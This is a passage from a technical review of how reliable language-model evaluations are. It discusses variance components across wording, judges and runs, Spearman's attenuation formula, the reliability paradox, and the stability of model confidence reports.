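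Many services do not reveal token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) identifies likely near ties without them by looking for prompts that produce more than one first token at temperature 0. The paper proves that, as the temperature approaches zero, tied prompts become extremely sensitive to small changes in the model, while prompts with one clear leader become insensitive. The answers most easily changed by rounding are therefore also the most easily changed by model updates. The paper also describes infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

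When a tester pools runs from before and after a model update, the effect of the update can look exactly like random sampling variation. Suppose a model gets a question right 90% of the time before an update and 50% afterwards, and the tester runs each version equally often. The pooled accuracy is 70% and the variance is 0.21, the same as for a single model with p = 0.7. Sampling within the two versions contributes only 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. The other 0.04 comes from the difference between the versions, and more runs of either version would not remove it.

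Lin advises recording the model version and the date of every query. Testers can also repeat a fixed set of questions at the start and end of a study. If they alternate between prompt wordings throughout the study, a model update will not look like an effect of wording.

### More runs or more questions

Let pᵢ be the model's probability of answering question i correctly. Let V_q be the variance of pᵢ across questions, and V_r the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If N questions are a random sample from a larger pool and the model answers each one R times, the standard error of its average score is

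SE = √[(V_q + V_r/R) / N]

Adding questions reduces both terms, but adding runs reduces only the second. If the model's overall accuracy is P, V_q + V_r equals P(1 − P). The table below shows standard errors, in percentage points, for three invented benchmarks on which a model averages 70%.

| Questions × runs | Every pᵢ is 0.7 (V_q = 0) | Mixed (V_q = 0.12) | 70% always right, 30% always wrong (V_q = 0.21) |
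|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 100 × 10 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Using 1,000 calls on new questions gives an estimate of average accuracy at least as precise as using them on reruns, and usually much more precise. Reruns are more useful when suitable questions are scarce, or when only accuracy on a particular set of questions matters. In the second case, V_q no longer contributes to the standard error, which is √[V_r/(NR)].

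Reruns also help in comparing two models. Giving both models the same questions cancels out much of the variation in question difficulty, and averaging over reruns reduces the variation between runs. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by at least 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant when they get different questions and one run each. Using the same questions lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

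Across many benchmarks, Wang found that run noise usually exceeded question noise in such paired comparisons at temperatures from 0.7 to 1. On one programming benchmark, question noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2. *VANTAGE-Bench* calls the choice of questions the dominant source of uncertainty. This is consistent with Wang's finding because the benchmark's models ran at temperature 0, where there is little run noise.

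Whether a stated confidence of 95% in tungsten is justified depends on p, the probability that the model gives that answer to that question. Estimating p requires repeated runs of the same question, not new questions, and the estimate applies only to the wording used. If p is 0.7, reducing the standard error to five percentage points takes 84 runs.

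## How the sources of variance compare

An evaluator has to vary the wording and run each version several times in the same experiment to compare the effect of wording on p, the probability of a given answer, with the noise between runs. Comparing studies that each vary only one condition cannot settle this, because they use different questions and models. A few recent studies vary several conditions together and divide the variance among them.

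### Safety verdicts and MMLU answers

Messing provides the most detailed example. In one demonstration, three models judged whether responses to hazardous requests were safe. The 141 items, each a request with a response, came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Every judge rated every item under five wordings of the instruction and three temperatures (0, 0.7 and 1), eight times each, which makes 50,760 verdicts. The equation for a single verdict is

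X = μ + q + w + t + j + qw + qt + wt + qj + wj + r

where q stands for the item, w for the wording, t for the temperature and j for the judge. The remainder, r, holds the noise between runs and every interaction of three or more conditions. A verdict is itself a model's answer to a question, so the judge terms measure how far the models' answers differ.

In the April 2026 version of the paper, the item × judge interaction made up 44% of the variance of a single verdict. The judges disagreed mainly about which responses were unsafe. Residual variance made up 28%, differences between items 22%, and the item × wording interaction 4%.

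The November 2026 version gives shares of a different total, the variance of the average verdict over the whole design. The choice of judges accounts for 43.8% of this total, item × judge for 16.7%, and wording for less than 0.5%. The similarity between the 43.8% and the earlier 44% is a coincidence, because the two figures describe different components. Averaging over 141 items and three judges divides the item × judge variance by 423 but the variance in the judges' general strictness by only 3. If strictness made up 1% of the variance of a single verdict, it would still add about three times as much variance to the average as an item × judge interaction that made up 44%.

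For MMLU, three models answered 200 questions, and software compared each answer with the key. The April version attributes 49.6% of the variance of a single score to questions (43.4% within subject categories and 6.2% between them), 20.6% to the question × model interaction and 19.8% to the residual. The general effect of wording accounts for 0.5%, which Messing calls negligible. The question × wording interaction accounts for 7.6%, and it matters more than the general effect for the stability of individual answers.

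If we regroup these shares to describe one model's answers, the question × model interaction counts as real differences between questions, and the reliability of a single call is 70.2/(70.2 + 7.6 + 19.8), or about 0.72. The safety components give a reliability of 0.67 for a single verdict by a single judge, but only 0.22 if the verdict is supposed to hold across judges.

Both calculations depend on an equation that has no term for question × wording × model. Suppose a certain wording makes GPT-4o, and no other model, miss the question about tungsten. That effect is included in r with the noise between runs, although a user of GPT-4o would want to know about it. The true share of wording is therefore probably larger than 7.6%, and that of run noise smaller than 19.8%. Messing's eight repetitions of every combination would allow a separate estimate of the missing term.

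The models are also old. Both demonstrations used GPT-4o, from 2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 2025. The safety demonstration also used Claude Haiku 4.5, and the MMLU demonstration used DeepSeek Chat v3.1, both from 2025. Messing ran a smaller check on 24 safety items with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The item × judge share was 60.6% for these judges and 23.8% for the original three on the same items. Messing concludes that the disagreement does not come from mixing strong judges with weak ones. The comparison supports this, but 24 items and three judges are few, and a share can rise just because another component has shrunk. The check did not cover newer models' answers to MMLU.

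### Small shares that do not average out

The April version also reported that the usual standard error on MMLU was 57% too small. A wording share of only 0.5% can have this effect because the usual formula divides the spread of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, but adding questions does not reduce an error that affects them all.

The published components are enough to check this. With one model, one wording, 200 questions and eight runs, the sources that vary from question to question contribute a variance of about 0.1155/200, or 0.00058, which gives the usual standard error of 2.4 percentage points. Wording's general effect and the wording × model interaction together make up 2.0% of a total variance of 0.144, or about 0.0029. With a single wording, adding questions doesn't reduce this part, so the full standard error is √(0.00058 + 0.0029), or 5.9 points.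 The usual standard error is thus about 59% too small, close to the 57% that Messing reported. With 2,000 questions it would be 86% too small, because it would shrink to 0.8 points and the full one only to 5.4.

The algebra is sound, but the 57% is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary rewording. The April data included the faulty fifth prompt that Messing later excluded, and without it, all the wording terms together account for only 2.7% of the variance of the average. Even in April, wording had little effect on two of the three models, and the usual 95% intervals contained the target 93% of the time, as often as the corrected ones. The November summary's claim that standard errors are 53% to 70% too small applies to the safety task and a political ideology rating task.

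The same thing can happen with any condition that an evaluator samples only once or a few times. Messing also had models judge 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' responses. With a single judge and a single wording, the usual 95% interval performed reasonably at 100 matches but contained the target only 78% of the time at 2,000, because it kept narrowing around the average for that one judge and wording. Stanford AIMS Lab similarly notes that adding items does not fix disagreement between raters.

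Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests AI agents on 89 tasks that they carry out through a computer's command line, and it is scored without judges. Its published intervals account only for variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. The harness, the software that runs a model as an agent, also raises or lowers models' scores, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When Messing also accounted for the harness and the choice of tasks, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

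### Creative tasks, brand descriptions and language ratings

Prompts accounted for a much larger share of the variance in a study of creativity. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. An automated scorer rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5. The choice of model explained 40.9% of the variance in a response's average originality, the prompt 36.4%, their interaction 12.1%, and differences between runs 10.6%.

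All ten prompts set the same task. One is a baseline, and five use different strategies, such as giving an example, telling the model to avoid generic ideas, or telling it that it is the most creative person on the planet. Only four make minor changes: new phrasing, a formatting rule, a different order of information, and typing errors. Originality under these four was on a par with the baseline. The 36.4% therefore mostly measures the effect of asking for something different, and is weak evidence about answer stability as defined here.

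The prompt affected some models' rankings more than others'. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second under every prompt, whereas Grok 4.1 ranked first under the "most creative person" prompt and as low as 11th under others. When Haase and colleagues analyzed the number of ideas instead of their originality, the prompt's share of the variance fell to 4.2% and the share of runs rose to 33.7%. Part of this contrast comes from the scoring, because each originality score is an average over about 48 ideas, which removes much of the random variation before the analysis, whereas the number of ideas is not averaged.

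The published interval for the 36.4% figure is narrow, from 35.8% to 37.1%. Haase and colleagues calculated it by resampling runs while keeping the same models and prompts, so it shows how much the figure would change with another 100 runs, but not with another ten prompts, which could change it far more.

*Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) analyzes 12,933 answers about 20 brands, collected using eight languages, three providers and 15 prompts. A classifier labeled each answer positive, neutral or negative, and its confidence set the size of the score. Language accounted for 26.5% of the variance in scores and brand for 1.5%. For comparing brands, Φ for a single answer is therefore about 0.015.

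That result depended heavily on English. The classifier marked 591 of 1,620 English answers as negative, or 36%, but only 77 of the 11,313 in other languages, or 0.7%. Without the English answers, the language share fell to 5.1%. The variance between brands fell by 47%, but the total variance fell by 65%, so the brand share rose to 2.2%. The English answers may have been more negative, but the classifier may also treat English differently. Of the eight languages, only English appears in its documented sentiment training data, which consists of tweets. As Żatuchin recognizes, the study's design cannot separate these two explanations.

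In Kishore's simulated ratings of learners' English, 67.5% of the variance comes from real differences between the learners' responses, and the largest source of error is the response × model interaction, at 9.5%. Kishore's design also estimates the three-way interaction, which Messing's equation leaves in the remainder. This interaction (4.5%) is larger than the response × prompt interaction (3.2%). If only one of the models were used, the two together (7.7%) would exceed the noise between runs (6.7%).

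### Why the shares do not carry over

| Study | Object | Scale | Facets varied | Shares of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messing, safety, April | 141 items | Safe or unsafe, one verdict | Wording, temperature, judge, run | Items 22%, item × judge 44%, item × wording 4%, remainder 28% |
| Messing, safety, November | The same items | Average verdict | The same | Judges 43.8%, item × judge 16.7%, wording under 0.5% |
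| Messing, MMLU, April | 200 questions | Right or wrong, one answer | Wording, temperature, model, run | Questions 49.6%, question × model 20.6%, question × wording 7.6%, wording 0.5%, remainder 19.8% |
| Messing, MMLU, November | The same questions | Average accuracy | The same, with four wordings | Questions 79.9%, all wording terms 2.7% |
| Haase and colleagues, originality | 12 models | 1 to 5, averaged over ideas | Prompt, run | Model 40.9%, prompt 36.4%, model × prompt 12.1%, run 10.6% |
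| Haase and colleagues, fluency | 12 models | Number of ideas | Prompt, run | Model 51.3%, prompt 4.2%, model × prompt 10.8%, run 33.7% |
| Żatuchin, all answers | 20 brands | Sentiment, −1 to 1 | Language, provider, prompt | Brand 1.5%, language 26.5% |
| Żatuchin, without English | 20 brands | Sentiment, −1 to 1 | The same, with seven languages | Brand 2.2%, language 5.1% |
| Kishore, simulated | 120 learner responses | 0 to 5, one rating | Prompt, model, run | Responses 67.5%, response × model 9.5%, all prompt terms 11.5%, run 6.7% |

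The rows use different totals and different kinds of prompt, so the thirteenfold gap between creativity and MMLU in the last column doesn't mean that prompts matter thirteen times as much for creativity. Even within one subject, the shares of variance can depend heavily on the form of the reply. Messing had the same three judges assess the ideology of texts in two ways. Differences between items made up 72% of the variance when the judges rated texts from 1 to 5, but only 13% when they chose between pairs of texts. The item × judge interaction made up 13% of the variance in the ratings and 30% in the pairwise choices.

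The shares also depend on the statistical scale. In the safety study, the item × judge share rises from 44% to 87% on the logit scale, because about 94% of the verdicts were "safe" and that scale magnifies differences between probabilities near 0 and 1.

Messing also simulated planning a study of one model with variance components estimated on another. Plans for a noisy, cheap model based on a steadier, stronger one had errors of 55% to 59%, and plans for the reverse case had errors of 127% to 154%. The choice of the most useful improvement was wrong only 9% to 13% of the time. An evaluator can reasonably borrow another study's rough order of priorities, but not its percentages.

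### The missing facet

None of these studies treats the order of answer options as a separate facet. Haase and colleagues' "information order" prompt rearranges the instruction, and their task has no answer options. Kishore's four prompts differ in the order of the rating scale's descriptions, but also in the assigned role and requested output, so the prompt component includes any effect of order. Wang's analysis of run and question noise has no facet for wording or order.

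In a pilot of Messing's ideology comparisons, the judges chose the second text of a pair 81% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 92% of the time. Balancing the order and correcting for position lowered the overall rate to 66%. Claude Haiku 4.5 still chose the first text in only 5% to 15% of cases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash chose it in 55% to 71%. The main effect of the judge accounted for 20.7% of the variance in these comparisons. Some of that is probably position preference, which the analysis counts as a difference between judges.

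*LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) lists order and position effects next to paraphrasing among the sources of variation that researchers should test, and recommends swapping the order as a check. But it puts order and paraphrasing in one group, so a study that followed the grouping literally would not separate their effects.

As a result, these studies cannot show whether a model's answers depend more on wording or on option order, or whether the two interact. If the MMLU options stayed in one order throughout, the reliability of 0.72 calculated above is too high for a set of conditions that includes other orders. The reordering tests by Ok and colleagues, which did not vary the wording, give a rough idea of how large the effect of order might be. Order accounted for about a fifth of the disagreement between two differently ordered calls to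 GPT-6 Luna, and for none of it with GPT-6.1 Sol.

### How large a pilot to run

Since the shares do not transfer, Messing recommends a small pilot on the task at hand:

| Design | Calls | Approximate cost | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 items × 2 wordings × 3 runs | 180 | Under $1 | A rough indication of the largest source |
| 30 items × 3 wordings × 3 temperatures × 3 judges × 5 runs | 4,050 | $16 | The order of the components, and projections good to within 20–30% |
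| 150 items × 5 wordings × 3 temperatures × 3 judges × 8 runs | 54,000 | $75 | The full study used to check the pilot |

Messing checked the middle design on the ideology task. The design identified the largest component under both forms of reply. Its projection of the full study's error variance was within 5.8% for paired comparisons, but 25.5% too low for ratings from 1 to 5. The test was lenient because the pilot data were a subset of the full data.

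The 180-call pilot uses only one model, so it cannot detect the item × judge interaction that dominated the safety verdicts. Adding two more judges would take 540 calls in total. The pilot also keeps the options in one order, and testing a second order with one model would take 360. In Messing's simulations, pilots identified the better improvement more than 90% of the time when one source of variance clearly dominated, but did little better than chance when wording and run noise were closely balanced.

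Averaged over 1,000 simulated pilots, the estimated wording component was 4% to 5% too high with two wordings, and the bias was below 4% with three or more. Any one pilot with two wordings can be much further off, because it estimates the general effect of wording from the difference between those two.

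## Whether a valid measure must be reliable

The strong form of the claim about self-assessments depends on the general testing rule that "Reliability is Necessary for Validity", a heading in Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter. The chapter's reason is that a procedure that gives a different result every time cannot be measuring anything about the model. This argument supports a more limited conclusion than the rule taken literally, which would disqualify most evaluations of language models because hardly any of their scores repeat exactly.

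The argument's first premise is that a valid score tracks what it is meant to measure, and so must correlate with it. The second is that error in the score is unrelated to what is being measured. Error therefore adds to the variance of the scores without adding to the correlation, and the larger its share of the variance, the lower the maximum possible correlation.

### Spearman's attenuation formula

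The psychologist Charles Spearman put this argument in mathematical form in 1904. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* quotes his explanation that two sets of observed values correspond only through the true values behind them, so error has "attenuated" the real relationship. Let X be a model's score on each question, with true score T_X, and let Y be another score for the same questions, such as stated confidence, with true score T_Y.

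If the errors are uncorrelated with the true scores and with each other, they contribute nothing to the covariance of X and Y, which equals the covariance of T_X and T_Y. They do increase the variances. Since reliability ρ is the true share of the variance, the standard deviation of T_X is √ρ_X times that of X, and likewise for Y. Dividing the covariance by the observed standard deviations gives

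r_XY = r_T × √(ρ_X × ρ_Y)

where r_T is the correlation between the true scores.

In the example used to introduce generalizability theory, one call per question had a reliability of 0.615. Suppose that one confidence figure per question has a reliability of 0.50 and that the true correlation is 0.60. The evaluator will observe a correlation of 0.60 × √(0.615 × 0.50), or 0.33. Spreading 32 calls over several wordings and orders raised the 0.615 to 0.91, and averaging four parallel confidence figures would raise the 0.50 to 0.80. The observed correlation would then be 0.60 × √(0.91 × 0.80), or 0.51.

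Because r_T cannot exceed 1, the observed correlation cannot exceed √(ρ_X × ρ_Y), which is 0.55 for the single calls. But only a reliability of zero forces the correlation to zero. Scores with a reliability of 0.20 could still correlate at 0.45 with an error-free measure. An evaluator can also detect a weaker correlation by using more questions. An 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level would require about 68 questions if the expected correlation is 0.33 and about 28 if it is 0.51.

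Results in Anand (2026), *Ask Which, Not How Good*, allow a rough check of the formula. Anand used language models as judges to score systems that summarize articles. Going from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised Eρ² from 0.711 to 0.959. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the judges' scores and the consensus of three experts rose from 0.596 to 0.710. The formula predicts that a correlation will rise by a factor of √(0.959/0.711), or 16%, and τ rose by 19%. The formula strictly applies to ordinary correlations, not rank correlations, so the close match may be partly luck. Anand treats the fact that τ rose proportionally less than Eρ² as a sign that reliability is not validity, but the square root in the formula would make the rise in τ smaller in any case.

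An evaluator can also reverse the formula, dividing 0.33 by 0.55 to recover the true correlation of 0.60. *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* gives a table for this correction. The result is accurate only if both reliability estimates are accurate and the assumption about the errors holds.

### Reliable for what

The same answers can have very different reliabilities, depending on what the evaluator wants to tell apart. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires, one statement per request, at temperature 1. Three statements appeared twice in the same questionnaire with identical prompts. Of the 139 pairs of valid replies, 70.5% matched exactly, and the first and second replies correlated at 0.55. Another 35 statements appeared in two different questionnaires with the same response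 scale. When the researchers averaged each model's replies over these 35, the averages from the two appearances correlated at 0.915.

The two correlations come from different statements, and the 35 shared statements also appeared under different questionnaire instructions, so the gap does not cleanly measure the benefit of averaging. That benefit depends on how consistently the models differ across statements. If every statement ranked the models in the same way apart from error, the Spearman-Brown formula would turn a reliability of 0.55 per statement into 0.98 for the average of 35. If the models' true positions on the statements were unrelated, the average would have a reliability of only 0.55, because the real differences would cancel out as fast as the errors. The observed 0.915 suggests that models differ in a fairly consistent way across these statements, which supports comparing their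 averages but not relying on any single reply.

An evaluator may instead want a profile of each model's strengths, for instance whether it does better in chemistry than in law. Suppose that the scores in both domains have the same variance across models, that each has a reliability ρ of 0.90, and that they have a correlation r of 0.80 with each other. The reliability of the difference between a model's two scores is

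(ρ − r) / (1 − r) = (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.50

Subtracting one score from the other removes the ability they share but keeps the error in both. The same answers could therefore rank the models well in each domain but poorly indicate which domain suits which model.

Reliability also depends on what counts as a "model". In Anand's main study, judges scored 42 systems made from 14 models, each with three prompt configurations. With one judge and unlimited prompts, Eρ² on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended prompts, could reach 0.600 for telling the 42 systems apart but only 0.404 for telling the 14 models apart. Differences between configurations of the same model made up 55.7% of the variance between systems, and they no longer count as signal when the aim is to compare models.

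### Equal stability, unequal reliability

Comparing closely matched models raises the same problem as weighing the jockeys on the bathroom scale. Psychometricians call it restriction of range. If benchmark scores have an error standard deviation of 2 percentage points, reliability is 0.96 for models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, but only 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20, for models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The answers are equally stable in both groups, but with the smaller spread, the scores' highest possible correlation with an error-free measure falls from 0.98 to 0.45.

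Anand found the same effect when he restricted the comparison to ten current frontier models. The share of score variance due to differences between systems fell from 4.5% to 2.8% on MT-Bench, and from 16.6% to 1.9% on prompts he had selected because systems scored differently on them. The proportional drop was much smaller on Arena-Hard, another set of open-ended prompts, where the share fell from 19.2% to 15.7%. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the extreme case, a benchmark so easy that the best models get nearly everything right. The scores cannot distinguish between these models, even though each model's answers may hardly ever change.

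A low coefficient is therefore weak evidence of unstable answers. The standard error of measurement is better evidence, because it expresses the error in the units of the score:

SEM = SD(X) × √(1 − ρ)

The standard error of measurement (SEM) is 2 points for both groups above. Lee and Harris describe it as relatively insensitive to who takes the test, though it cannot be compared across different scoring scales. Anand recommends reporting the smallest detectable difference between two systems, which is 1.96 × √2 × SEM. This difference is 5.5 points in both groups, even though their reliability coefficients are 0.96 and 0.20.

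#### The reliability paradox

A finding can be very dependable even when the measure behind it has low reliability. In the Stroop task, people name the ink color of a printed word and take longer when the word itself names a different color. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, cite a project in which every participating laboratory reproduced this effect. Yet a person's Stroop score, which is how much longer they take when the word and ink conflict, often has low test-retest reliability, as Krajcsi (2026) explains in *Reliability and statistical power*.

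Hedge and colleagues trace the paradox to two meanings of "reliable". Experimenters want an effect that nearly everyone shows to about the same degree, because variation between people makes an average effect harder to detect. Researchers who study individual differences need that variation to rank people consistently. Tasks that became popular with experimenters therefore tend to be poor at measuring individual differences.

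Krajcsi states the difference mathematically. Reliability depends on the ratio of true variance to error variance, while the power to detect an average effect depends on their sum, so neither reliability nor power can be calculated from the other alone.

The same thing can happen with language models. Suppose that moving an instruction lowers the accuracy of 20 models by an average of 10 points, and that the losses have a true standard deviation of 1 point and an error standard deviation of 2. The t statistic for the average loss is 10/(√5/√20), or 20, which is overwhelming evidence that the change lowers accuracy. The reliability of the individual losses is only 0.20, so the data are a poor guide to which model loses the most accuracy. An evaluator who discarded the data for low reliability would lose a sound result about the average.

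A better test can sometimes make individual differences easier to measure. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes new versions of the Stroop and similar tasks that encourage people to process the conflicting information. Two of the new versions reliably estimated individual differences in under 100 trials each.

### When the errors are correlated

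The attenuation formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. If they have a correlation of r_E, the formula gains a second term:

r_XY = r_T × √(ρ_X × ρ_Y) + r_E × √[(1 − ρ_X) × (1 − ρ_Y)]

With the single-call reliabilities of 0.615 and 0.50, an error correlation of 0.8 adds 0.35 to the observed correlation. If the true correlation is 0.60, the evaluator observes 0.68, which is above the supposed maximum of 0.55, and correcting it for attenuation gives an impossible 1.23. If the true correlation is zero, the evaluator still observes 0.35, about the same as the 0.33 that a true correlation of 0.60 produces when the errors are independent.

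Errors in a language model's answers and confidence figures can correlate for many reasons. When a model writes an answer and a confidence figure in the same run, an unusual turn in its reasoning or a particular wording can affect both. Human tests have a related problem. According to Helmer Johnson's *Test Reliability and Correction for Attenuation*, differences between supposedly equivalent forms of a test lower its reliability coefficient but do not tend to lower its observed correlation with other tests, so the standard correction raises that correlation too much. An evaluator would make the same mistake by using one wording for both answers and confidence, then correcting their correlation with reliabilities calculated across many wordings.

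Taking the two measures from separate runs and different wordings makes it more plausible that their errors are independent. But it also discards any information in a confidence figure about the particular answer it accompanied, which may be what the evaluator wanted to know.

Errors can also correlate between repetitions of one measure, which inflates its apparent reliability. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judges initially answered 99.8% of repeated calls with a stored copy of an earlier response, so the judges appeared to have no run-to-run error.

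A tendency that affects every run in the same way is harder to detect, because it counts as part of the true score. Plisiecki and colleagues found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models across the 45 questionnaire scores. It partly reflected how readily a model endorsed statements about inner experience and how socially desirable the statements were. Scores for two traits may therefore correlate because this tendency affects both. Repeating the questionnaires more times would only measure the tendency more precisely.

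### Moss on validity without reliability

Pamela Moss, a researcher in educational assessment, challenged the rule itself in a 1994 article, "Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?". The article concerns assessments such as portfolios, in which readers interpret a body of work as a whole and in context. Members of a hiring committee similarly read the same file, argue about it and revise their views, and nobody correlates their independent ratings. Moss argued that a conclusion reached this way can be valid because it fits all the evidence and withstands challenge from informed readers.

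Mislevy (1994) replied in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?* that the answer depends on the definition. There can be validity without reliability if reliability means only a correlation between raters or a coefficient such as KR-20 (Cronbach's alpha for right-or-wrong items), but not if it means that the evidence is credible enough for the intended inference. Someone who uncritically accepts weak evidence may reach a correct conclusion by coincidence, but Mislevy would not call it valid. Matters, Pitman and O'Brien (1998), in *Validity and reliability in educational assessment and testing*, likewise keep a role for classical test theory but argue that contextual judgment should play a larger part than it had.

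Mislevy's distinction applies well to language models. One computer-checked proof is valid evidence that a model can prove a theorem, even if its next 99 attempts fail. The check makes the evidence credible, so the evaluator does not need agreement between runs. But the evaluator needs repeated attempts to claim that the model usually proves such theorems. Moss's approach is less useful for a bare confidence figure because there is no body of work for a reader to interpret.

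### Loevinger and the attenuation paradox

Jane Loevinger argued in 1954 that higher reliability is not always better, though the attenuation formula might suggest it is. She named the problem the attenuation paradox. Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, traces it to work by Harold Gulliksen in 1945 and Ledyard Tucker in 1946. Tucker imagined a test whose items are all equally difficult and perfectly reliable. Anyone who passes one item passes them all, so the only possible scores are zero and full marks. The test is perfectly reliable but can only divide people into two groups.

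If ability follows a normal distribution and the items divide the group in half, the test has a reliability of 1 but a correlation with ability of only √(2/π), or 0.80. Suppose the items are replaced with 20 less consistent ones of the same difficulty, and ability has a correlation of 0.6 with the underlying performance on each. Alpha falls to 0.86, but the total score's correlation with ability rises to 0.92 because the scores now spread out between zero and 20.

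Frederic Lord objected that the ordinary correlation is the wrong measure because the relationship between ability and test score is curved. In *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* (Lord, 1954), he found that the paradox still occurred with a measure suited to curved relationships, but over a smaller range. He also thought that people had greatly exaggerated how often it arises in real tests. According to Engelhard's *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, Tucker accepted the result in theory but still considered it safer for reliabilities to be too high than too low.

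The paradox is consistent with Spearman's limit. The perfectly reliable test could have had a correlation of 1 with ability but fell short, while the other test came close to its limit of 0.93. Loevinger's point is a reason not to maximize a reliability coefficient for its own sake. An evaluator could do this by keeping only near-duplicate questions, or by adding very weak and very strong models to a comparison. *True-Score Reliability or Rasch Validity?* shows the second effect. Classical reliability kept rising as the range of ability widened, even after the test had become too easy or too hard to place many of the people taking it.

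### What cut-offs such as 0.70 rest on

Researchers often treat 0.70 as the minimum acceptable reliability. They usually cite a textbook by the psychologist Jum Nunnally. In the 1978 edition, he suggested 0.70 for the early stages of research, 0.80 for basic research and at least 0.90 for important decisions about individuals. In the 1967 edition, he had accepted 0.50 or 0.60 for early work. These figures were an experienced researcher's advice and don't follow from a theorem. Anand calls 0.80 the "conventional" threshold without explaining why, and Stanford AIMS Lab uses 0.90 as an example of a target.

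The table shows what different reliabilities mean in practice. The last two columns assume that true scores and errors are normally distributed.

| Reliability | Highest correlation with an error-free measure | 95% margin of error, in standard deviations of the scores | Pairs ranked in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.45 | ±1.75 | 35% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | ±1.39 | 25% |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | ±1.07 | 18% |
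| 0.80 | 0.89 | ±0.88 | 15% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | ±0.62 | 10% |

The evaluator has to decide how much error is acceptable for each use of a measure, because nothing changes abruptly at a reliability of 0.70. A reliability of 0.50 may be enough to test whether two things are related across a thousand questions, but 0.90 may be too low for deciding which of two similar models to deploy.

A fixed cut-off can also make a trivial difference look important. Anand calculated the highest Eρ² that a single judge could reach on MT-Bench with the benchmark's own scoring instructions. With all the data, the maximum was 0.804, and 860 prompts would have been enough to reach 0.80. After he matched the data to those from another scoring method, the maximum was 0.798, so no number of prompts would have been enough.

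## How repeatable confidence reports are

The attenuation example in the previous section assumed that a single confidence figure has a reliability of 0.50. Measured correlations between two confidence reports on the same questions range from about zero to 0.88, depending mostly on what changes between them. Slightly different wording usually produces a similar report, but a different format, such as a decision instead of a number, can produce an almost unrelated one.

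### Figures that barely react to the answer

Confidence should stay the same when only the wording changes. It should usually change when the answer does, because two conflicting answers to a factual question cannot both be right. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measure these requirements separately. With confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, their measures for one question are

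robustness = 1 − SD of confidence across equivalent prompts

stability = 1 − SD of confidence across equivalent answers

sensitivity = |D(different) − D(same)|

where SD is the standard deviation, and each result is averaged over all questions. For robustness, the model answers under ten wordings of the instruction with greedy decoding. Only wordings that lead to the same answer as the first one count, so a change of answer cannot pass for a change of confidence. For the other two measures, the model answers a single prompt ten times at temperature 0.7, and GPT-4o groups the answers by meaning. Stability uses the largest group. D(different) is the average gap in confidence between answers in the largest group and answers in the smallest, and D(same) is the average gap within the largest group. "Stability" here describes the confidence figure, whereas answer stability describes the answer.

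Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models, although they tested only five of the ten on GPT-4o. They used 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets. The table gives the lowest and highest result across the four sets for five of the methods.

| Method | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.03–0.08 |
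| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.94–0.95 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.16–0.20 |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether the answer is true | 0.93–0.95 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal state after the answer | 0.86–0.92 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.10–0.23 |
| Classifier reading the internal state before the answer | 0.96–0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence is one of the most stable methods, but it hardly changes when the answer does. Its average sensitivity was 0.057, meaning that switching to a conflicting answer moved confidence only about six points out of 100 more than switching to an equivalent one. Sensitivity was barely higher when one answer was right and the other wrong (0.089) than when both were right or both wrong (0.084). Across methods and models, higher sensitivity tended to go with lower stability (rank correlation −0.80).

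A method can be useful without reacting to the answer. The classifier in the last row reads the model's state before any answer exists, so it can only estimate how likely the model is to get the question right. It still separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.82, because some questions are harder than others.

High sensitivity is not always good either, because the measure does not depend on which answer is correct. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. It sometimes answered "concave", which is correct, with a confidence of 0, and sometimes "convex", with a confidence of 1. Its stability and sensitivity for this question were still both a perfect 1.00.

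A robustness of 0.99 also doesn't guarantee high reliability. Robustness is 1 minus a standard deviation, so it resembles the standard error of measurement more than a reliability coefficient. The average robustness of stated confidence was 0.986, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.4 points out of 100. If the standard deviation of a model's confidence between questions were also 1.4 points, its reliability would be only 0.50.

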